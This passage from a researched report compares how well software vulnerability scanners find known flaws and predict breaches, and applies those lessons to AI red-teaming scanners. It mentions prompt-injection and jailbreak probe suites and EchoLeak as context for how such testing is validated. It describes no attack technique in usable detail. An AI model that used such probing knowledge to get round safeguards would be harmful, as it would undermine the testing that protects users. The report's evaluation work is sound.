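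## How software scanners performed against known vulnerabilities

Comparing a scan with a bug bounty gives only a rough estimate of recall, because both lists of flaws are incomplete. Researchers test ordinary software scanners more directly. They run a scanner on the vulnerable version of a program whose flaws are already public and count how many of those flaws it finds. Scanners that do well on artificial flaws have usually found far fewer natural ones.

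### Static analysis and dynamic scanning

Static analysis tools read a program's code without running it. The simplest ones search for risky patterns, such as calls to functions that often cause memory errors, while others trace how data moves through the program. Dynamic scanners send inputs to a running program and check how it responds.

An AI probe suite is closer to a dynamic scanner than a static one, since it also tests a running system from outside. This is true even of a "static" probe suite, which is called static because its prompts do not change. In software testing, "static" means that the program does not run during the test.

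Software scanners are only partly comparable to AI scanners. A software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, so researchers can check whether a scanner flagged that code, but a model's susceptibility to role-play jailbreaks has no such location. Web applications also tend to respond to the same input in the same way, unlike models.

Most of the recall studies below test static analysis tools. These studies are relevant to AI scanners because both kinds of tool mostly search for failures that somebody described in advance.

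### Planted flaws and natural ones

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six tools on 27 C and C++ programs containing 192 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The best tool, an unnamed commercial product, found at most 53% of them. Many earlier evaluations had used artificial flaws and reported detection rates of around 80%. Infer, one of the six tools, had found 79% of the flaws in four categories of the Juliet Test Suite, a standard collection of small test programs.

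That figure comes from the loosest of four scoring rules, which counted a flaw as found if a tool flagged any affected function for any reason. The best tool found 36% of the flaws when it had to flag every affected function, 30% when it had to flag at least one for the right class of flaw, and 20% when it had to flag every one for the right class. Across the four rules, it missed between 47% and 80% of the flaws. Under the loosest rule, more than 40% of its hits named the wrong class of flaw.

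Combining tools reduced the share of vulnerabilities missed to between 30% and 69%, but the best combinations also flagged about 15 percentage points more of the code's functions. The test covered about 55,000 functions, of which only 223 contained a catalogued flaw, so this meant roughly 8,000 more functions to check. Many developers do not combine tools. *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Bennett, Hall and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,003 developers and found that only 20% used static security tools, and 59% of those did not use more than one.

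Some of the misses occurred because a tool failed to produce results. CodeQL, a widely used tool, produced none for one group of programs after more than two weeks, so Lipp and colleagues counted it as missing all 59 flaws in that group.

NIST, the US standards agency, tested eleven tools on a version of Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, with 49 natural bugs and 26 planted ones (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023, *SATE VI Report*). Three tools found nothing. Excluding zero scores, the tools found an average of 29% of the planted bugs and 9% of the natural ones.

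The planted bugs also gave a misleading ranking of the tools. The tool that found the most planted bugs, 11 of the 26, found only one of the 49 natural ones. Three tools found no planted bugs. Of the rest, the one that found the fewest tied for third place on the natural bugs.

Part of the gap arose because the planted bugs were simpler on average. The eight tools that found anything detected between 25% and 69% of the bugs that NIST rated low in complexity, but at most 14% of those it rated high. NIST tried to make the planted bugs realistic but concluded that it had fallen somewhat short. But nine of the planted bugs were too hard because they relied on a pattern that such tools could hardly ever recognise, so the gap would probably have been wider without them.

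These results suggest that testing an AI scanner on a deliberately unsafe model, as Kaur recommends, could overstate its performance, because a scanner might catch planted flaws more easily than accidental ones. Software studies can't settle whether this happens with AI models, but the test would be stronger if it also included models with known accidental flaws.

### Rankings that changed on real code

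*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free tools on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 short artificial test cases, about half of them vulnerable, and on 165 real, catalogued vulnerabilities in open-source Java programs. A tool got credit only if it flagged the right part of the code for the right type of flaw.

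| Tool | F1 score on artificial flaws | Natural flaws found, out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 |
| SpotBugs with a security plug-in | 82.8% | 17 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 |

Of the seven tools, Contrast ranked first on the artificial flaws and last on the natural ones. Horusec ranked first on the natural flaws but found only 12.7% of them. Together, the tools found 48 natural flaws, or 29%.

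The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.05, so a tool's rank on the artificial test was almost no help in predicting its rank on real code. Excluding Contrast would raise the correlation to about 0.5, but seven tools are too few for a reliable estimate. The columns also measure slightly different things, since an F1 score accounts for false alarms.

Of the 165 natural flaws, 38 came from one library and were all of a similar kind, and the tools found none of them. Without that library, the tools together would have found 48 of 127 flaws, or 38%. Similar flaws, like near-duplicate probes, make a test set less informative than a varied set of the same size.

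Most of the flaws the tools missed were of types they had rules for. For example, 57 of the flaws involved unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds an object from data that an attacker may control. The tools had rules for this but missed 52 of the 57.

Li, Chen and colleagues trace many of the failures to flaws that are spread across a real program's code. In a typical artificial case, a few lines take a value from the user and use it directly to open a file. In one real case, one part of the program stored a file path from the user and another part used it later, so a tool had to follow the value between them. Counting the flaw types a scanner covers can therefore overstate what it will find, and the same applies to counting the risk categories in AI agent benchmarks.

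### Warnings in the right place for the wrong reason

To check whether the tools were detecting the flaws themselves, Li, Chen and colleagues also ran them on versions of the programs in which developers had fixed the flaws. A tool that gives the same warning before and after a fix has probably reacted to something else in the code. SpotBugs and its plug-in still reported 16 of the 17 flaws they had found, and Horusec still reported 6 of its 21.

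*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested five tools on 815 code changes that had contributed to 319 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The best single tool, Flawfinder, gave a warning somewhere in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, and the five tools together did so for 78%. But at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability, so these percentages are generous estimates of how often the tools detected the vulnerability itself.

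An irrelevant warning can still help if it leads a person to read the right code. Charoenwet and colleagues calculated that reviewers who read the flagged functions first could read up to 13% less code before reaching a vulnerable function. They did not test this with real reviewers, who might look only for the problem the warning describes.

### Parts that a dynamic scanner cannot reach

A dynamic scanner can test only the parts of a program that it can reach. Web scanners explore a site by following links and filling in forms, then send malicious inputs to the pages they find. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, note that vendors often market these tools for "point-and-click pentesting", penetration testing with little or no human help. But scanners often missed parts of a site that were behind forms, links generated by JavaScript, or Flash programs, which were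 then common on the web.

Doupé and colleagues tested eleven commercial and open-source scanners on a realistic web application that combined different types of vulnerability with different obstacles to exploration. A test like this can separate two reasons for a miss. The scanner may never have reached the vulnerable page, or it may have reached the page and failed to recognise the flaw. Recall depends on both:

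recall = share of flaws in the parts reached × share of those flaws that the scanner recognises.

A scanner that reaches the parts of a site that contain 60% of its flaws, and recognises 70% of the flaws there, has a recall of 42%. If its makers tested it only on easily reached pages, they would report 70%. *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* (Khalil, 2018), a follow-up on open-source tools, points out that people often give these scanners only a site's main address and ask them to scan the rest.

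AI scanners have the same limitation, and it may matter more for them as applications gain tools and data sources. If a report lists only the pass rate, readers can't tell whether an email route like the one in the EchoLeak case resisted every attack or the scanner never tested it.

### Scanners that use language models

Language models have changed recall, the share of known flaws that scanners find. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven tools on 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were research tools that use a language model within a fixed procedure for finding flaws, and four were traditional analysers. The table adds up the published results, with GPT-5.4 as the model in all five research tools.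 The totals differ because some tools handle only certain types of flaw.

| Tool | Type | Known flaws found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General agent | 192 of 265 | 72% |
| INFERROI | Research tool | 33 of 50 | 66% |
| Codex | General agent | 165 of 265 | 62% |
| IRIS | Research tool | 33 of 105 | 31% |
| SpotBugs | Traditional | 23 of 155 | 15% |
| CodeQL | Traditional | 37 of 265 | 14% |
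| Semgrep | Traditional | 7 of 215 | 3% |
| LLMDFA | Research tool | 1 of 39 | 3% |
| RepoAudit | Research tool | 2 of 110 | 2% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional | 0 of 110 | 0% |
| KNighter | Research tool | 0 of 110 | 0% |

The general agents found several times as many flaws as the traditional tools, and newer models may do better. But using a language model was not enough by itself to find many flaws. RepoAudit and Codex ran the same model and were tested on the same 110 flaws in C and C++ projects, but RepoAudit found two and Codex found 66. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that Codex can explore the code freely, while RepoAudit follows a fixed routine.

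The tools missed many vulnerabilities because they lacked information about which of a project's own functions reserve and release memory. When the researchers supplied that information, recall for memory leaks rose from 6% to 56% for CodeQL, from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. AI scanners might similarly find more if given a description of the application under test, which some already request.

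The agents' recall figures may be too high because the 265 flaws came from published collections, and some could have been in the models' training data. The researchers turned off internet search, but that does not remove what a model has already learned.

The researchers also ran the tools on 24 live projects and parts of projects, most in versions newer than the models' training data. Nobody has a full list of flaws in this code, so the test could measure false alarms but not recall. Claude Code gave 131 warnings, of which 103 were false. Codex gave 44, of which 9 were false. For CodeQL, 86% of the sampled warnings were false in C and C++ projects and 77% in Java projects.

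Codex's low rate of false warnings calls for some caution because Codex itself judged which warnings were false, including its own. People checked 621 of these judgments and agreed with 94%, so a large error across all tools is unlikely, but Codex could still have judged its own warnings more leniently.

### A benchmark from a scanner vendor

Pellew and Raza (2026) compared 15 security scanners in *RealVuln*, including one sold by their employer, Kolega.Dev. Despite the title, they tested the scanners on 26 Python applications built with deliberate flaws for teaching and hacking competitions, not on production code. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, along with 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look unsafe but are not.

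Kolega.Dev found the most flaws, 81%, but only 39% of its warnings were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent with a general security prompt, found 50% of the flaws, and 79% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep found 18%, the most of the three rule-based tools.

Which scanner came first depended on the formula. The main ranking used the F3 score, which gives recall nine times as much weight as precision:

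F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

On this measure, Kolega.Dev scored 73.0 out of 100 and Sonnet scored 51.7. On the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, Sonnet came first with 60.9 and Kolega.Dev came sixth with 52.4. Pellew and Raza argue that missing a flaw is worse than checking a false alarm, which is reasonable for a high-risk system, but a small team that can check only a few warnings might prefer Sonnet.

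Their results do not support their further conclusion that specialised security scanners form a top tier under every formula. Five general models beat Kolega.Dev on F1, and the only other specialised scanner, from GitHub's security researchers, found less than 8% of the flaws.

The researchers disclose their conflict of interest and have published the labels, scanner outputs and scoring code so that others can check the work. They also acknowledge that the models probably saw some of these applications in training. The gap between language models and rule-based tools is consistent with the results of Li, Jiang and colleagues, who tested naturally occurring flaws, but the exact scores are weak evidence of recall in production code.

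### What a list of known flaws leaves out

All the studies of natural flaws rely on lists of reported vulnerabilities. Like incident records, these lists omit flaws that developers found with a scanner and fixed before release, so they can make a scanner look worse than it is. If a scanner found 60 of a program's 100 flaws and the developers fixed those 60, a researcher who later ran it on the released program would see it miss all 40 remaining flaws, although its recall before release was 60%.

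The size of this effect depends on how many developers had already used the tools. If the survey by Bennett and colleagues is a good guide, most had not, so the effect may be modest. The lists can also make scanners look better than they are, because they omit flaws that nobody has found, which scanners may be especially likely to miss.

A scanner with low recall can still be useful, because a warning about a real flaw helps even if the scanner misses many others. The tools were much better at finding simple flaws, and the traditional ones were quick enough to run repeatedly. In the tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, Semgrep averaged less than a minute per project and CodeQL about 21 minutes. Delaitre and colleagues conclude that static analysis is a useful way to find real security bugs in large programs, and advise users to try tools on their own code before relying on them.

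Recall also gives every listed flaw equal weight, whether or not an attacker could use it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static analysers and concluded that the vulnerabilities these tools detect are rarely exploitable and that most evaluations use test sets too small for a robust assessment. None of these recall studies tracked later attacks, so they cannot link scan results to breaches.

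## Whether software scans and security certificates predicted breaches

A scanner that misses most flaws can still predict problems if the flaws it finds tend to occur alongside flaws it misses. For example, if programmers who leave obvious errors in their code also leave subtle ones, counting the obvious errors will show which code is riskier. Researchers have tested this in ordinary software by comparing scan results with defects, with vulnerabilities reported later and, in a few cases, with breaches.

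### Warnings as a sign of other defects

*Static Analysis Tools as Early Indicators of Pre-Release Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) examined 199 components of Microsoft's Windows Server 2003, totaling 22 million lines of code. For each component, it compared the number of defects per 1,000 lines found by a static analysis tool with the number that testers and other teams found by other means before release. The rank correlation was 0.58 for PREfix, a thorough tool that Microsoft ran on all the Windows code, and 0.37 for PREfast, a quicker one that developers used on their own machines. Developers did not record everything that PREfast found, which may partly explain its lower correlation.

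They then used 132 randomly chosen components to build a formula that combined both tools' findings, and applied it to the other 67. The rank correlation between predicted and actual defects was 0.56, and between 0.50 and 0.54 in three more random splits. The tools' findings therefore predicted moderately well the defects that the tools had not found themselves.

Nagappan and Ball also used the tools' findings to classify components as fault-prone or sound, and got 165 of the 199 (83%) right. That figure may overstate how well the method worked, because if 80% of the components were sound, calling all of them sound would have been right 80% of the time. To protect company data, they did not report how many fault-prone components the method missed.

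This study measured defects found before release, not failures that customers experienced. Nagappan and Ball cite an earlier study at Nortel, a telecoms company, that looked at failures in the field. In a commercial system of 800,000 lines of code, static analysis findings and the amount of recently changed code together were a statistically significant indicator of those failures.

Other researchers used reported vulnerabilities as the outcome. Walden and Doyle found a strong correlation between warnings from Fortify, a commercial static analysis tool, and entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Across past releases of four widely used server programs (Sendmail, Postfix, Apache httpd and OpenSSL), increases in warnings from one release to the next correlated moderately with increases in the rate at which people discovered exploitable bugs. But the absolute number of warnings was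 only weakly related to the discovery rate, so it was not a safe way to compare different programs.

If AI scanners behave similarly, a developer comparing two versions of one chatbot has better grounds for a prediction than a buyer comparing two companies' chatbots. Discovery rates, like counts of bug bounty reports, also depend on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities.

### Forecasting breaches from outside a network

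*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) forecast actual security incidents. It used 258 external measurements of each organisation's network, collected without the organisation's cooperation. Five were signs of poor management, such as websites with untrusted security certificates and mail servers that would forward anyone's email, and one was the size of the network. The rest tracked spam, phishing and hostile scanning from the organisation's internet addresses, using public blacklists updated daily.

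The researchers took more than 1,000 incidents between August 2013 and December 2014 from three public collections, including defaced websites, attacks that knocked sites offline and data thefts. They trained a statistical model on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later ones. At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those that did not. At another, it flagged 88% and 4%, respectively.

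The chance that a flagged firm will have a breach depends on how common breaches are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 firms will have a breach, and a model flags 90% of the firms that will have one and 10% of the others. The model would flag 1,080 firms, of which 90, or about 8%, would have a breach.

| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
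| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged firm will have a breach is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 8.3%.

The model catches nine in ten breaches, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. A flagged firm is still about 74 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one. An insurer could use that difference to set prices, but a buyer who rejected every flagged firm would turn away 990 that would not have had a breach. At the setting that catches 88% of breaches and wrongly flags 4% of the other firms, 18% of flags are correct.

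Recorded incidents were much rarer than 1% in the data. The researchers divided the internet into about 2.9 million blocks of addresses by owner and had roughly 1,000 victims. At that rate, only about one flagged owner in 320 would be a recorded victim. Overall accuracy is also a useless measure here because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that labelled every organisation safe would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every breach.

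The five signs of poor management are the measurements most like a scan report. On their own, they predicted breaches less well than each of the other three groups of measurements, but they added useful information when combined with them. The best single group described how an organisation's malicious activity changed over time, including how long each bad period lasted and how often a new one began. Liu and colleagues suggest that these measurements reflect an organisation's people and processes, which change more slowly than the threats it faces. How quickly an AI company fixes failures might similarly predict incidents better than the number of failures in one scan, though none of the AI studies described so far tested this.

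Forecasts up to a year ahead were about as accurate as forecasts one month ahead. The longer forecasts were also a fairer test, because the researchers measured all the test organisations over the same two months. In the one-month version, they measured victims and non-victims in different months, so the model could have picked up changes in the blacklists over time.

Liu and colleagues believe that organisations greatly under-report incidents, so some of the supposed non-victims had probably been attacked. The model may therefore have partly learned which organisations get into the news. When another company hosted a victim's website, the researchers often had to score the host's whole network instead of the victim's.

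The researchers also checked five of the largest breaches of the period. With a cut-off of 0.85, the model flagged four and missed the retailer Target, which scored 0.84. This is weak support, because the researchers chose the cut-off as an illustration and Home Depot scored exactly 0.85. They scored JP Morgan through a hosting company it used.

### Payment-card scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

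The payment card industry's security standard requires online shops that accept cards to pass a scan by an approved company every quarter. Only large merchants need an on-site audit, so most shops rely on these scans and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested the certification process on a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six companies, four of which were on the industry's approved list. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and had the shop scanned again, until the company certified it.

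| Scanner | Approved | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification | Of those, already detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 1 cost $2,995 a year and Scanner 4 cost $495, but they gave the same results because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's system. Scanner 2, the best of the six, cost $2,190.

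All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. None of them detected either of the two planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form. They missed these flaws even though each company sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, according to the shop's logs. A report can therefore list thousands of completed checks and still miss a basic flaw.

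All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should lead to automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but only two of the companies required a fix. A certificate therefore depends on what a company counts as a failure as well as on what its scanner finds, and a better scanner would not have made the other companies require a fix.

A company has to pass a supervised test on a deliberately flawed system to become an approved vendor. Passing it did not guarantee good results on another system with planted flaws. The four approved companies had presumably all passed, yet their scanners missed between 8 and 13 of the 29 detectable flaws in the researchers' shop.

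Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own lightweight scanner, which ran only tests that would not disturb a live site. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed the required scans, because banks ask for proof, but they could not confirm this for each site. Many of the flaws were hard to exploit. The most common, on 63% of sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other companies. To exploit it, an attacker would first have to tamper with one of those scripts.

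The researchers did not track which sites later had breaches, so their results are evidence that the certificates gave false assurance, not that they failed to predict breaches. But if nearly every shop holds a certificate, it cannot show which shops are riskier, however strict the written standard is.

### A missed flaw at Equifax

In 2017, attackers stole personal information from Equifax, a US credit reporting company. The breach affected at least 145.5 million people, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The attackers entered through a website where customers could dispute errors in their credit records. The website ran a version of Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications, that had a publicly known flaw.

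The report describes two scans for the same flaw. A US government team announced the flaw on 8 March. Two days later, unidentified outsiders scanned Equifax's systems, found the vulnerable website and confirmed that they could run commands on it. Equifax scanned its own network about a week after the announcement and did not detect the flaw. The warning it had sent to staff did not reach the people responsible for the website because the mailing list was out of date.

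The flaw was new but well described, so the scanner did not lack the right test for it. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, later alleged that Equifax had not set up its scanner to search all of its public websites. Like the web scanners that never reach parts of a site, Equifax's scan came back clean because it had missed the vulnerable system, which the outsiders did check.

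The data theft began on 13 May and lasted about 76 days. The size of the breach depended on weaknesses beyond the Struts flaw. GAO reports that the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them expand from the three databases connected to the website to 48 others. Even a scan that had found the flaw would not have shown how much damage it could lead to.

One case cannot show how often a clean scan precedes a breach. As with AI incidents, the public record leaves out companies whose scans found the flaw in time.

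### Breaches at companies with certificates

Thieves took data on 40 million payment cards from Target in 2013, although the company was marked as compliant with the card industry's security standard, as Rahaman and colleagues note. Target's chief executive said the company had been certified that September, about two months before the thieves began collecting card numbers.

When a certified company is breached, the card industry usually replies that the company's compliance had lapsed. In 2009, after a breach at the payment processor Heartland, Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that nobody had yet found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. The industry's reply has some merit, because a certificate describes a system on the day of the assessment, and a company can install vulnerable software the next morning.

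But the reply does not make the certificate a useful predictor. Banks and customers can see whether a company holds a certificate, but not whether it is still compliant on a given day, which investigators usually determine only after a breach. If every breach leads to a finding that the company was not compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the certificate.

To show that compliance protects companies, somebody would have to examine breached and unbreached companies equally closely and find fewer violations at the unbreached ones. If 86% of ordinary sites have a disqualifying flaw, as the 1,203 shopping sites suggest, investigators will usually find one at a breached company, whether or not it contributed to the breach.

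An AI vendor whose chatbot failed after a clean scan could make the same kind of reply, saying that the model, its instructions or its tools had changed since the scan. If that were true, it would be a reason to scan more often, but the buyer would still have relied on a pass rate that did not describe the system in use.

### Severity and likelihood

The payment-card rules require shops to fix any flaw with a severity score of 4.0 or more on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score reflects how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage that could do. It does not measure how likely attackers are to use the flaw, but many organisations have used it to decide what to fix first, as though it did.

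Allodi and Massacci's *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014) tested that practice with a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. The doctors started with patients with the disease, found similar people without it, and compared how many in each group smoked. Allodi and Massacci started with flaws that attackers had exploited, matched them with similar flaws from a public database, and compared the severity scores of the two groups.

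"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS severity score was no better than picking flaws at random. Whether someone had published code demonstrating an attack was a significantly better sign of risk, and the best sign was whether criminals were selling a tool that exploited the flaw. Both signs reflect what is available to attackers, which a severity score leaves out.

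FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). For every flaw on the public CVE list, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. It bases the estimate on facts such as the flaw's age, the product's maker and whether attack code is public. FIRST updates the scores daily and can compare them with attempted attacks recorded by sensors on real networks.

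FIRST published one such comparison, using version 3 of EPSS and about 139,000 flaws in October 2023. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers went on to try to exploit.

| Rule for what to fix | Share of flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
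| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Attackers tried to exploit about 2.8% of all flaws that month. A flaw with a high severity score was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as an average one to be targeted, which broadly fits what Allodi and Massacci found. A flaw that EPSS rated at 10% or more was about 24 times as likely. A security team that used EPSS would have had about one-twentieth as many flaws to fix, but it would have left more than a third of the exploited ones unfixed.

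FIRST released version 4 in March 2025, so these figures describe an older model. EPSS also has limits that would remain in a newer version. The sensors record only attacks that they can recognise, and an attempted attack may not lead to a breach. The forecast covers attempts anywhere in the world, so it does not predict whether a particular company will be attacked. A rarely attacked flaw may still need an urgent fix if it exposes a hospital's patient records.

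Separating likelihood from severity has become more important as the number of known flaws has grown. Public records gained more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also grown, but a team that fixed every severe flaw would spend most of its extra effort on flaws that nobody attacks. The 1.4% is not directly comparable with the 2.8% above because the two figures come from different records of attacks.

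AI scanners mostly rank their findings by judgments of importance. Garak's tiers, for example, are closer to a severity score than to a forecast. They do not show how often attackers use a technique, so a system could fail a top-tier probe whose technique no attacker uses.

### What the successful forecasts had in common

EPSS and the breach forecasts by Liu and colleagues both relied on outcomes observed separately from the measurements used to predict them, so the developers could find out when a forecast was wrong. Payment-card certificates have no such check, because a scanning company can certify a flawed shop every quarter without learning whether thieves later broke in.

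Both also had far more cases than the AI studies. Liu and colleagues had over 1,000 incidents, and EPSS had thousands of exploited flaws. This matters because the outcome is rare. If 1% of systems have a serious incident in a year, a study of 50 systems would probably record none, and no statistical method could connect their pass rates with incidents.

Regular rescoring matters too, because attackers change what they do. An obscure flaw can become dangerous on the day someone publishes code that exploits it. EPSS can raise the flaw's estimated probability of exploitation soon afterwards, while its severity score may stay the same. An AI jailbreak can spread just as suddenly, so a pass rate from before it became popular may be a poor guide to how a system handles the attacks it faces a month later.

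Thousands of organisations can run the same vulnerable version of a program, so a sensor on one network can detect an attack that also threatens the others. Defenders of AI applications would find this advantage hard to copy, because these applications often combine a model with their own instructions, data and tools, and the same prompt may succeed against one and fail against another. Even with a good forecast of which jailbreaks attackers will try, defenders would have to test the particular application to estimate how many would succeed.

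## How a vendor could test its scanner against failures in the field

A vendor of AI vulnerability scanners could test its scores much as FIRST tests EPSS, by making forecasts and comparing them with what happens later. It would have to settle the details before it knows the outcomes. Otherwise it could choose the probes, the period or the definition of an incident that makes its product look best. The work has six steps:

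1. State the claim, naming the kind of system, the kind of failure and the period.
2. Freeze one version of the scanner and use it on every system in the study.
3. Define what counts as a failure in the field.
4. Record each system's exposure.
5. Register the forecasts, with a date, before anyone sees the outcomes.
6. At the end of the period, score the forecasts against simple rivals, such as the previous year's incident rate.

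### Settling the details in advance

A vendor could test the claim that customer-service chatbots that pass fewer than 90% of prompt-injection probes will leak private data at least twice as often per million conversations over the next year as those that pass more. The claim that the scanner "identifies risky systems" is too vague, because almost any result could support it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell similarly conclude that a safety score is useful only if testers report the details that shape it and match them to the claim.

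Freezing the scanner means keeping its detectors and thresholds unchanged as well as its probes, since Erez and colleagues found that changing the detector alone can change a success rate dramatically. Some commercial products change as customers use them. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* explains that customers can correct the product's verdicts, which its judge then uses as feedback in later scans of the same target. Later verdicts may be more accurate, but two scans of an unchanged system could give different pass rates. A vendor can avoid this by selling the newest version and running a frozen one alongside it for the study.

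The vendor should also keep the frozen probes private. One of the five safety benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) said that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because models soon learn it in training. If models learned the probes during a study, pass rates would rise for reasons unrelated to incidents.

Defining a failure can be hard. Another of the five developers, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm. Getting usable labels from them took training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. A scanner vendor would find data leaks easier to classify than bad advice. The people who classify events should not see the scan scores, because they might be quicker to call a borderline event an incident if they knew the system had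 scored badly.

The unit of exposure should fit the failure, such as conversations for a chatbot or tool calls for an agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, notes that insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. These measures are crude, because one firm may occasionally use AI to summarise documents while another of the same size has AI agents serving all its customers. Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, can also mislead. Models that reason at length can use many times more tokens for the same task, which would make their incident rate per token look too low.

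### Turning pass rates into a forecast

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% report mainly the share of tests passed or failed. It proposes weighting those results by how common each kind of request is in real use:

expected failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category.

The review illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from a public benchmark and the mix of queries in WildChat.

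| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column applies the formula to the published inputs, because the review's table appears to have swapped the results for violence and sexual content. The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but the expected number of failures on sexual requests is about six times as high because users make them far more often.

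The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests in the same category. OpenAI's experience with its Challenging Prompts suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. WildChat's users may also differ from a particular company's customers, so a vendor should use that company's own traffic where it can. The weighting also leaves out severity, even though one failure on extremism could do more harm than many on sexual content.

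To estimate financial losses, the review extends the calculation to copyright claims against a platform with 1,000 daily users and about 3.65 million queries a year:

1. About 1% of queries, or 36,500, match known jailbreak patterns.
2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, fails on 0.6% of them, or 219.
3. About 0.2% of those failures, or 0.44 a year, lead to a lawsuit or payment.
4. A typical award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which the review rounds to $10,000.

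The result is very rough. The 1% includes jailbreaks that have nothing to do with copyright, and the $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the ordinary average when a few awards are huge. Separating the factors is still useful for validation, because a scan supplies only the 0.6%. If the forecast of losses turned out to be wrong, the vendor could check whether the error came from the scan or from one of the other estimates.

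The vendor also has to specify whether it is forecasting the rate of failure or the total. In the review's trial benchmark of conversations with US teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated total potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. These totals depend on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice, and nobody observed the harm.

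### Scoring the forecast against simple rivals

A scanner can appear to predict incidents when it has only detected what kind of application it is testing. In the invented example below, a system-year is one system in use for one year.

| Type of application | Pass rate | System-years | Incidents | Incidents per 100 system-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | High | 400 | 4 | 1 |
| Internal tool | Low | 100 | 1 | 1 |
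| Public chatbot | High | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Public chatbot | Low | 400 | 20 | 5 |

Overall, systems with low pass rates have 4.2 incidents per 100 system-years and those with high pass rates have 1.8, but within each type of application the pass rate makes no difference. A vendor could use the overall rates to advertise that a low score more than doubles the risk, even though a buyer could have made the same forecast from the type of application, without a scan.

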